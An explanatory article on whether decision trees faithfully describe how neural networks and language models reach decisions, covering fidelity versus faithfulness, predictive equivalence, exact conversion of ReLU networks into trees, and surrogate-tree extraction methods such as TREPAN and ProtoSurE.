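# Decision Trees as Faithful Accounts of How Language Models Decide

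## What a decision tree claims about a language model

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. Statisticians have fitted trees to data for decades, largely because people can read the result. Since the 1990s, researchers have also fitted them to neural networks, hoping the tree would show how the network decides. Trees are appealing for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because a model's computation involves billions of numbers, while a tree with a dozen questions fits on a page. But a tree can reproduce a model's decisions without describing how the model makes them.

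### Trees and additive models

A bank might use a decision tree to lend to people with high incomes and low debts. The tree first tests whether the applicant earns more than 40,000 a year. If not, the verdict is "reject". If so, the tree tests debt, and the verdict is "approve" if the applicant owes less than 10,000 and "reject" otherwise. Each test is a split, and the first is the root. Income and debt are the features. The end points, which hold the verdicts, are leaves, and the sequence of splits from root to leaf is a path. The depth of the tree is the number of splits on its longest path, which is two here. The path for someone who earns 30,000 has only one split, because the tree rejects them on income alone.

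A path can also be read as a rule. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, treats each path as a list of conditions that together lead to a verdict. In its trees, each leaf holds class probabilities, and the tree predicts the most probable class. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) adds two requirements that writers usually leave implicit: no path may contradict itself, and every possible input must fit exactly one path.

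An additive model works differently. It gives each feature a separate contribution and sums them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a model of this kind, a logistic regression, to the choices of language models between two options, such as two drugs that differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

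Here p is the probability that the language model picks option A, each d is A's advantage over B on one attribute (from −2 to 2), and each β is that attribute's weight. One extra step of safety adds the same amount to the sum whether the drug's efficacy is high or low. The formula has no order of evaluation, and no attribute can make another irrelevant.

In a decision tree, the value of one feature often determines whether another matters. The bank considers debt only when income is high, so its rule is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An additive score can still reproduce this particular rule. If high income and low debt each earn one point and the bank approves applicants with two points, every decision matches the tree's.

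An additive score fails when one feature reverses the effect of another. Suppose a lender approves salaried applicants with low debts and business owners with high debts, on the theory that an owner's debt signals investment. A tree can represent this rule with employment at the root and a debt split on each branch. An additive score cannot, because both approved cases (salaried with low debt, owner with high debt) would have to score above the cut-off, and both rejected cases (salaried with high debt, owner with low debt) at or below it. But the two pairs contain the same four contributions, so their totals must be equal. A good fit by a tree is therefore weak evidence against an additive account unless the data include cases that the additive account cannot fit.

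### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the update as a running sum:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (a⁽¹⁾ + m⁽¹⁾) + … + (a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾)

The hidden state after layer l is the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the layers up to l have added. In each layer, the attention part, a, brings in information from other tokens, and the second part, m, processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and compares it with a stored list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which the model converts into a probability. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and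 repeats the computation for the next one.

The word "sequential" means different things when applied to a model's layers, its chain of thought, and a decision tree. Layers run in the same order for every input, because each layer can use only what earlier layers produced. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a sequence of tokens, and the model runs through all its layers to produce each one. In a tree, the sequence of questions depends on the input, and some applicants never reach the debt question.

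None of these orders determines another. A model could in principle work out income and debt in parallel in the same layer and then write about debt first, and a tree with income at the root could still match all of its verdicts.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers study in place of the complex one it imitates. To make a surrogate tree, they run the complex model on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its outputs. According to Hall's *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), practitioners then assume that features which appear high and often in the tree are important in the original model, and that features directly above or below one another may interact. Hall warns that few theoretical guarantees support these assumptions, and advises checking the tree's errors every time.

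The usual check is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which applies the idea to trees drawn from language models, gives a definition that amounts to:

fidelity = (number of test inputs on which tree and model agree) / (number of test inputs)

A tree that agrees with a model on 96 of 100 loan applications has a fidelity of 0.96. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, an early paper by Craven and Shavlik, distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which compares the tree's answers with the correct ones instead of the network's. Copying the network's mistakes raises a tree's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

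The figure also depends on which inputs the researchers test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from equality on every input in the domain, with other standards in between. For some networks, mathematicians can write down a tree that equals the network on every input in the domain.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an account matches the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the word in this sense. For explanations that can simulate a model's output, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) instead defines faithfulness as how closely they approximate that output, which is also called fidelity. The first sense is more useful when the dispute is about how a model decides.

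Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A loan officer may find a tree that asks about income first persuasive because loan officers do the same. Her approval measures plausibility, but they argue that it cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation.

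They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, also treats the two properties separately because they do not necessarily correlate.

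Language models can give plausible explanations of their choices. Freedman and Toni asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Their additive formula predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one identified by the formula only 61% of the time. This gap does not show which account is wrong, since Freedman and Toni treat their formula as a reconstruction and do not claim to observe directly how the models decide.

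Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from the model somewhere. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs. By that standard, a tree could be a good account of how a model handles loan applications but a poor one of how it handles medical advice.

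### One lending rule, two trees

The bank's rule is "approve if income is high and debt is low". One tree for this rule puts income at the root, and another puts debt there. Income and debt each take two values, so there are only four kinds of applicant.

| Income | Debt | Income-first tree | Debt-first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Income, then debt: approve | Debt, then income: approve |
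| High | High | Income, then debt: reject | Debt: reject |
| Low | Low | Income: reject | Debt, then income: reject |
| Low | High | Income: reject | Debt: reject |

The two trees give the same verdict in every row, so each has a fidelity of 1 to the other, even though their sequences of questions differ in every row. No record of applications and verdicts, however long, could be evidence for one tree over the other.

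McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) open *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* with the same kind of "and" rule and call the relation between such trees predictive equivalence. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define two models as predictively equivalent if they give the same class for every possible input. They point out that this definition can be applied to any two models, so it can also be applied to a tree and a language model.

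The order of questions matters when information is missing. If the bank knows that an applicant's debt is high but has lost the income figure, the debt-first tree rejects the applicant at once, while the income-first tree cannot get past its first question. The order also changes measures of feature importance. McTavish and colleagues mention Gini importance, which credits each feature with how much its split reduces the mixture of verdicts.

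Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common, and the mixture in a group is measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share approved. Before any split, p is 1/4 and the mixture is 0.375. Splitting on income leaves one half with no approvals (mixture 0) and one half evenly divided (mixture 0.5), for an average of 0.25. Income's score is the reduction, 0.125. The debt split then removes the remaining 0.25, so debt scores twice as high as income. If the tree splits on debt first, income scores twice as high as debt, though the bank's policy is the same. In both trees the lower feature scores higher, which conflicts with the habit of treating features near the root as the important ones.

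Equivalent trees are also common outside toy examples. McTavish and colleagues used a dataset of 6,907 people that records who was arrested within two years of leaving prison, and collected all the trees that scored close to the best one. On average they found 12,785 trees, of which only 2,135 differed from one another in their prediction for at least one input. Most programs that fit trees return only one, and the order of its questions may be an arbitrary choice among several.

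The questions in a tree may not need an order. Craven and Shavlik allow splits that count conditions, so the single question "at least two of: high income, low debt" expresses the bank's whole policy. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a logical formula that doesn't depend on the order of the questions, and all equivalent trees reduce to the same formula. A researcher who reports the formula claims less than one who reports the tree, and evidence made up only of inputs and outputs supports only the smaller claim.

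The two loan trees are also a counterexample to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often rely on this assumption, and they describe it without defending it. It is still true that if a tree gives a different verdict from the model, the tree cannot be an exact account of the model's process. Low fidelity can therefore count against a tree, but a tree with high fidelity may still reach its verdicts by a different process from the model's.

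### Same answers, same dependence, same steps

The weakest claim about a decision tree is that it gives the same answers as the language model, either on the inputs tested or on all inputs. This claim is fully true of both loan trees.

A stronger claim is that the tree depends on the same inputs as the model, so that changing a feature affects both answers in the same way. Agreement on a sample does not establish this. Suppose the model decides by income, and everyone in the bank's files with a high income lives in one district while everyone else lives outside it. A tree that splits on district instead of income would match every decision on file, but would differ from the model on a high earner who moved out of the district.

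*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real dispute of this form. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS did so only through those correlations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a general problem, since variables often correlate and explanation models therefore often depend on different variables from the original model.

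If the tree matched the model on every possible input, the problem would disappear, because those inputs include the high earner in the wrong district. Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so researchers have to change inputs on purpose and observe the model's answers.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on a set of yes/no reading questions. They measured each model's confidence in "yes" over "no", then deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed that confidence. Across pairs of models, one model's confidence accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's. For the effects of deletions, the median was 45%. Part of this gap arises because models that answer the same questions correctly will have similar confidence. On questions that both models got right, the gap reversed, and the models agreed more closely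 on the effects of deletions than on confidence. The study compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't directly test trees, but it does show that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on what drives them.

The strongest claim is that the tree and the model go through the same steps. The loan trees give the same answers and respond identically to every change in income or debt, but their steps differ. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from inside the model. If a model worked like the income-first tree, its hidden states would carry the result of the income question before any computation used the debt figure, and for low earners no later step would use that figure at all. If it worked like the debt-first tree, the roles of income and debt would be reversed.

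## Mathematical proofs that networks can be rewritten as trees

Mathematicians can prove that, for a large family of neural networks, a decision tree can match the network on every possible input. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. This function is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments. The best-known example is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is "on" when its weighted sum plus the constant is positive, and "off" otherwise.

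If the network is also feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass from input to output without loops, it can be rewritten as an equivalent decision tree. Each split in the tree tests whether one neuron is on, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the output.

### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

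y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first neuron is on when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the second is on when x₁ > x₂. Once it is known which neurons are on, the formula no longer needs the ReLUs, because an "on" neuron equals its sum and an "off" neuron equals zero. If both neurons are on, for example, y = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.

| x₁ + x₂ > 1? | x₁ > x₂? | Formula in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
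| Yes | Yes | y = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| Yes | No | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| No | Yes | y = −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| No | No | y = 0 |

For the input (0.9, 0.6), the network computes h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, so y = −0.1. The first leaf gives −0.9 + 1.8 − 1, which is also −0.1.

Either neuron can be the root. Testing x₁ > x₂ first and x₁ + x₂ > 1 second leads to the same four leaves, because neither neuron uses the other's output. The network computes both at once, so whoever draws the tree chooses the order of the splits, as with the two loan trees.

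Tests from different layers cannot be reordered as freely. Suppose a second layer adds one more neuron, z = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), which is on when y is positive. Since y has a different formula in each leaf, the test for z differs too. When both first-layer neurons are on, the test is 3x₂ − x₁ > 1. When only the first is on, z is always on, and in the other two leaves it is always off. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the border between "on" and "off" for z bends at (0.5, 0.5). A linear split has a straight border, so no single split at the root can test z.

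Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but only five can occur here. A tree that only has to reproduce z can be even smaller. Its root tests whether x₁ > x₂. If so, the tree returns 3x₂ − x₁ − 1 when 3x₂ − x₁ > 1, and 0 otherwise. If not, it returns x₁ + x₂ − 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and 0 otherwise. This tree has four leaves and gives the same output as the network for every input. But when x₁ > x₂, it doesn't test whether the first neuron is on, although the network computes that neuron for every input.

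### The general theorem

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, makes the same argument for networks of any size. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, and leaving out the constants, the output is

y = W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀x

Each W is a table of weights. Each A contains one layer's on/off pattern, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Once the patterns are known, all the tables are constant and can be multiplied into a single set of weights on the original input. Stopping the multiplication at a later layer gives the test for whether each neuron in that layer is on. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to recurrent networks, which reuse the same layer at each time step.

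Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, state as a theorem that every feed-forward ReLU network has a multivariate regression tree with the same output on every input. "Multivariate" means that one split can combine several features, as x₁ + x₂ > 1 does. They add that the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", but this doesn't follow from the theorem. If a network that assesses loan applications were turned into such a tree, a split would test whether a weighted sum of income, debt, age and everything else on the form exceeds a threshold, rather than whether income alone exceeds 40,000. The split for the next neuron would test a different weighted sum.

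In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) define locally constant networks, whose output depends only on which neurons are on. In the simplest version, the network looks up the on/off pattern in a table and returns the value stored there, much as a tree returns the value stored at a leaf. Lee and Jaakkola prove that these networks can represent exactly the same functions as oblique decision trees, which are trees whose splits combine features.

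Lee and Jaakkola turn a network into a tree by replacing each layer with several layers of one neuron each. They turn a tree into a network by giving every split its own neuron in a single hidden layer. A tree of depth T has at most 2ᵀ − 1 splits. The network evaluates all of them at once, including those that a given input would never reach in the tree, and the table then selects the leaf. A loan network built this way would evaluate the debt question even for applicants with low incomes. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a network evaluates questions one at a time, since the same function has both a sequential form and a parallel one.

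The tree is also a much longer description than the network. Lee and Jaakkola show that a network with M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The weights in each split combine a shared set of weights with those of earlier splits, so the splits are not independent, and writing out the tree repeats the same few numbers in exponentially many places.

### How large the tree becomes

Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 neurons gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. He argues that many of these branches can be removed because their conditions contradict one another. In one experiment, he trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x². Its full tree had 16 leaves, but some paths tested whether x was below 0.32 after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing such redundant tests left five leaves.

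This small tree shows that the network had learned five straight segments, with borders at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, and had therefore missed the symmetry of x². For every x above 1, the network returns 3.47x − 2.83, so at x = 4 it gives about 11 instead of 16. But this network had only one input, so every split was a plain threshold on x.

With more inputs, geometry limits the number of leaves when there is only one hidden layer. Suppose there are two inputs and ten neurons. Each neuron draws a straight line across the plane, with "on" to one side and "off" to the other. The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first at most once, so it adds at most two regions. The third adds at most three, and so on up to ten. The total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, although ten neurons have 1,024 on/off patterns. For M neurons and d inputs, the bound is

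C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, d)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons from M. The saving disappears as inputs are added, and with ten inputs the formula gives all 1,024 patterns. A hidden state in a language model contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the bound offers little help there.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks that choose actions in small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The algorithm adds a split for a neuron only if the neuron could still be either on or off at that point in the tree. Further splits then compare the scores of the possible actions, because the network takes the action with the highest score. Chang and colleagues report that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the network's widest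 hidden layer, whereas it grew exponentially with earlier exact methods. The tree is meant for automatic safety checks, which ran up to 21 times faster on the tree in one task and up to twice as fast in another. These checks only need the tree to match the network exactly, so nobody has to read it.

### RENTT and its claim to ground truth

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), an attempt to use these trees as explanations. RENTT builds only the paths that a dataset uses, not the full tree. It runs every sample through the network, records which first-layer neurons are on, and creates a node for each pattern that occurs. It then computes the combined weights for each node and repeats the process for the next layer.

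The theory covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but the software handles only fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Monke and colleagues tested the software on nine datasets, eight of them with networks of only 12 hidden neurons. The tree's accuracy or error matched the network's on all nine.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Nodes in the tree |
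|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 12 | 39 |
| A linear formula in three features | 12 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 68 |
| Acceptability of cars | 12 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The forest dataset has 581,012 samples, so its tree has about 13 nodes per sample. The absolute-value tree is more revealing because the network had learned that function almost perfectly. A tree could describe the function with one split on whether x is negative, with −x in one leaf and x in the other. RENTT's tree has 39 nodes because its splits are based on the network's neurons, whether or not those splits matter to the output.

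RENTT is much faster than the earlier exact algorithm it was compared with. Its run time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for the older method. Monke and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, but they got these figures by extending a fitted line well beyond the networks they converted. Much of the gain comes from leaving out patterns that don't occur in the dataset, since the tree then cannot have more distinct paths than the dataset has samples.

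The trees that Monke and colleagues build are exact on the data used to construct them, which is a weaker result than the theorem. A new input may activate a combination of neurons that no earlier sample produced. The tree then has no path for that input, and the user has to go back to the original network to build one. Monke and colleagues, who claim that their trees can provide "ground truth explanations", acknowledge this limit. They note that removing only impossible combinations would restore equality on all inputs, but would take much more computation.

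They also say that the tree has the same inner logic as the network, which is partly right. Each path records which neurons were on, so it contains information about the computation, unlike a surrogate fitted only to outputs. But the tree puts the neurons of a layer in an order that the network doesn't have, and it applies the combined weights directly to the input instead of computing each layer's values from those of the previous layer.

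Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are too complex to read, so they summarise them as feature importance. One measure, the feature effect, is the feature's weight in the leaf's formula. Another, the feature contribution, is that weight multiplied by the feature's value. Both are exact within a leaf but can change abruptly at its border. In the two-neuron network, at the input (0.6, 0.59), raising x₁ slightly lowers y. If x₂ rises to 0.61, the second neuron turns off, and raising x₁ raises y. An explanation that reports only the first effect is correct for that input but omits the nearby border.

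Monke and colleagues then compared RENTT's scores with those of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate feature importance by altering inputs and observing the output. They take the large relative differences on classification tasks, from about 1,700% to more than 10,000%, as evidence that SHAP and LIME fail. But on the absolute-value task, SHAP's scores differed from RENTT's only by a constant, because SHAP measures each feature against the average prediction. At least some of the disagreement is therefore about what "importance" should mean, an ambiguity that Monke and colleagues mention. RENTT's scores are the ground truth under one definition, in which importance is given by the weights in the local formula.

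They also applied SHAP and LIME to each network and its matching tree, and found that a method's scores for the two could differ by more than 200%. They attribute this to the methods' dependence on how a model is implemented. The missing paths may also contribute, since these methods query a model at altered inputs that might never have occurred in the data.

### Why transformers fall outside the theorem

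Language models are transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of value vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from the tokens available to it. The softmax function produces the weights by turning a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another. Villani and McBurney show that multiplying the outputs of two layers produces higher-order formulas instead of linear ones, even when the on/off pattern is fixed.

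Suppose attention weighs two tokens, one with score a and value a, and the other with score 0 and value 0. The output is a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises by 0.73 as a goes from 0 to 1 and by 1.03 as a goes from 1 to 2. The slope changes continuously, so no finite set of linear leaves can match this function exactly.

Many language models also use smooth activations in the part of each layer that follows attention. In his abstract, Aytekin claims his result for "any activation function", but a smooth activation makes his tree infinitely wide even with a single neuron, and he concedes that this might not be useful. Approximating the curve with k straight pieces makes the tree finite, but it no longer equals the network, and M neurons have up to kᴹ combinations of pieces. Normalisation is another obstacle because transformers usually rescale each hidden state by a quantity computed from that same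 state, which is not linear. Aytekin treats normalisation as linear after training, which is true for networks that rescale by stored averages.

An exact tree for a language model exists in a trivial sense. The model has a finite vocabulary and accepts texts up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. A tree could test the first token, then the second, and so on, and store the model's answer to each text in a separate leaf. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, covering all ten-token texts would take about 10⁴⁷ leaves. The tree would list the model's answers without showing how the model reached them.

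No work published by October 2026 appears to give a more useful exact tree for a transformer with softmax attention. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) covers only feed-forward networks, as its title indicates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) works in the opposite direction, building attention layers that compute the maximum of several numbers. This shows that a transformer can imitate a piecewise linear function, but not that every transformer is piecewise linear.

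*Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) proves an exact equivalence for an attention layer, but the equivalence is with a machine that reads from a memory, not with a tree.

### The difficulty of checking equality

A researcher might instead propose a small, readable tree and try to prove that it is equivalent to a more complex model. This is straightforward if the model is also an ordinary tree. The researcher takes every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and checks whether any input can reach both. If one can, the two leaves must give the same output. Two trees with 100 leaves each have 10,000 pairs to check.

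The task becomes much harder when one side is a tree ensemble, a group of trees that vote on the verdict. Deciding whether a tree and an ensemble agree on every input is coNP-complete. A disagreement is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can rule out disagreements in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the models.

The proof uses satisfiability, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether some set of yes/no answers can meet m conditions at once, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". Each condition gets a small tree that votes yes when the condition holds, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of these 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble outputs yes only when all the conditions hold. If no set of answers meets every condition, the ensemble is equal to a one-leaf tree that always outputs no, and otherwise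 it is not. A fast general test of equality would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

ReLU networks can encode the same problem. If s counts how many parts of a condition are true, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. For m conditions, one more neuron can add these results, subtract m − 1 and produce a positive output only when every condition holds. Checking even a one-leaf tree against this network on all yes/no inputs is therefore just as hard.

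These results concern the worst case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that solvers for one common class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, and that many large instances are now solvable. It may therefore be possible to prove equality for a particular small network, although no method guarantees a proof.

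## Extracting a tree from a network's answers

Researchers build a surrogate tree from a network's answers. Unlike exact conversion, this doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works for any model that takes inputs and returns verdicts. The main algorithms predate modern language models, and their developers tested them on small models with tabular inputs, where each case is a row of numbers and categories.

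### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, starts with the network's training data and replaces each correct answer with the network's own before growing the tree.

Programs that fit trees usually run short of data near the leaves. If a bank has 500 past applicants and each split halves the group, a node four splits down has about 31 applicants, which is too few to choose the next split reliably. TREPAN solves this by generating new cases and having the network label them. At a node that only high earners reach, for example, it generates random applicants with high incomes. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real or generated, for every split.

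To choose a split, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding conditions, so "high income" might become "at least two of high income, low debt and long employment".

A formula determines which node to expand next:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at a node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees half the time. Multiplying reach by the rate of disagreement gives priorities of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first. A node stays a leaf once enough queries indicate that the network classifies nearly all inputs there the same way. Craven and Shavlik also limited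 each tree to 15 splits.

They used four datasets and networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard program, to fit trees directly to the correct answers.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
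| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5, although one TREPAN split can contain several conditions.

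The generated cases are not always realistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution, so it could produce an applicant who earns 20,000 a year and has a mortgage of two million. The network will label this applicant even though its training data included no one similar, and the tree may use up splits imitating the network's answers to such cases.

### Active sampling and stability

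An older method, born-again trees, generates cases from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node being split. If one case in a thousand reaches a node, the method has to generate about a thousand for each one it keeps. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this by modeling the training data as a mixture of bell curves, restricting the mixture to inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to the node, and sampling from the result. Because the mixture can contain several clusters, it also preserves some of the correlations between features that TREPAN ignores.

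They compared their trees with those of CART, another standard program, on twelve combinations of dataset and model. Their trees had higher fidelity every time, though often only slightly. For classification, they measured fidelity with an F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the model's with the share of the model's positive predictions that the tree reproduces. Their trees scored 0.956 to CART's 0.949 on a neural network that classified breast tumours, and 0.997 to 0.964 on one that classified skin diseases.

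To test stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest (an ensemble of trees) that predicted diabetes risk. They compared the trees in pairs, counting two corresponding nodes as equal only if both tested the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples used to choose each split, 52% of nodes were equal, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to 67% and 25%, so even the more stable method produced trees that differed at about a third of their nodes.

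Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", the tree their procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree has a fixed size and may still disagree with the model, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it.

The greedy tree also depends on who applies for loans. For the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low", suppose half of applicants have high incomes and 80% have low debts, with no correlation between the two. By the measure of mixture used earlier for this rule, a first split on income reduces the mixture by 0.32 and a first split on debt by 0.08, so the greedy tree begins with income. If instead 80% have high incomes and half have low debts, the two figures swap and the tree begins with debt, although the bank's policy is the same.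 If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the two splits tie, a case that the theorem excludes by assumption.

### Training a network to suit a tree

Another approach is to train the network so that a small tree will fit it. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, add two penalties to the error that training minimises:

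error + λ₁ Σ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖WᵀW − I‖₁

Each W is one layer's table of weights, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The first penalty pushes weights towards zero. A neuron with few non-zero weights depends on few inputs, so its border is closer to the single-feature split of an ordinary tree. The second penalty makes neurons in the same layer less likely to all depend on the same inputs. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two penalties.

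With these penalties, fidelity rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on a dataset of hospital readmissions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on a dataset of passenger survival on the Titanic, but stayed at 0.98 on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms.

Schaaf and colleagues then trained ten networks from different random starting weights and extracted a tree from each. In one setting on the mushroom data, fidelity rounded to 1.00, yet all ten trees agreed on only 52% of test cases. They mention that trees are unstable, but instability can explain little of the disagreement when the trees match their networks this closely. Most of it must have come from the networks, which had learned different rules.

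Since this approach changes the network to suit the explanation, it cannot explain a language model that somebody has already trained.

### Choosing features for text

Ordinary decision trees need tabular data or features that people design by hand, as Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in a survey of methods that combine trees with neural networks. A loan application form already has boxes for income and debt, but if an applicant instead writes to the bank, "I've been in steady work since 2019 and have nearly paid off the car", somebody has to decide which features to extract from the letter for the tree.

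The simplest features record whether a word occurs, but "debt" occurs in both "I have no debt" and "I am deep in debt". Features closer to the meaning, such as "the applicant has little debt", require a person or another model to read each letter. The tree then leaves out much of the decision process, because this reading happens before its first split.

The choice of features also limits what the tree can show. If a language model's answers depend on spelling mistakes, a tree restricted to income and debt cannot include spelling, though it may still have high fidelity if spelling correlates with income.

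### ProtoSurE

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) avoid hand-made features by comparing sentences with learned examples. Their surrogate, ProtoSurE, imitates language models that classify texts, for example by labelling hotel reviews as positive or negative. It splits a review into sentences and uses a separate, smaller language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It then measures how similar each list is to a set of prototypes, which are also lists of numbers. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences and change during training. People interpret a prototype by looking at the training sentence closest to it.

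In the worked example, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive total. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive total of 2.02 exceeds the negative total of 0.45, so the verdict is "positive".

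Wei and colleagues mention that a decision tree could make the final decision from the similarities, but the surrogate they describe in detail is additive, because it uses a linear formula and sums over sentences. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that ProtoSurE ignores the order of sentences and may miss interactions between them. For example, a guest might write, "The brochure promised a spotless room. None of it was true." The second sentence reverses the effect of the first, which additive models cannot represent in general.

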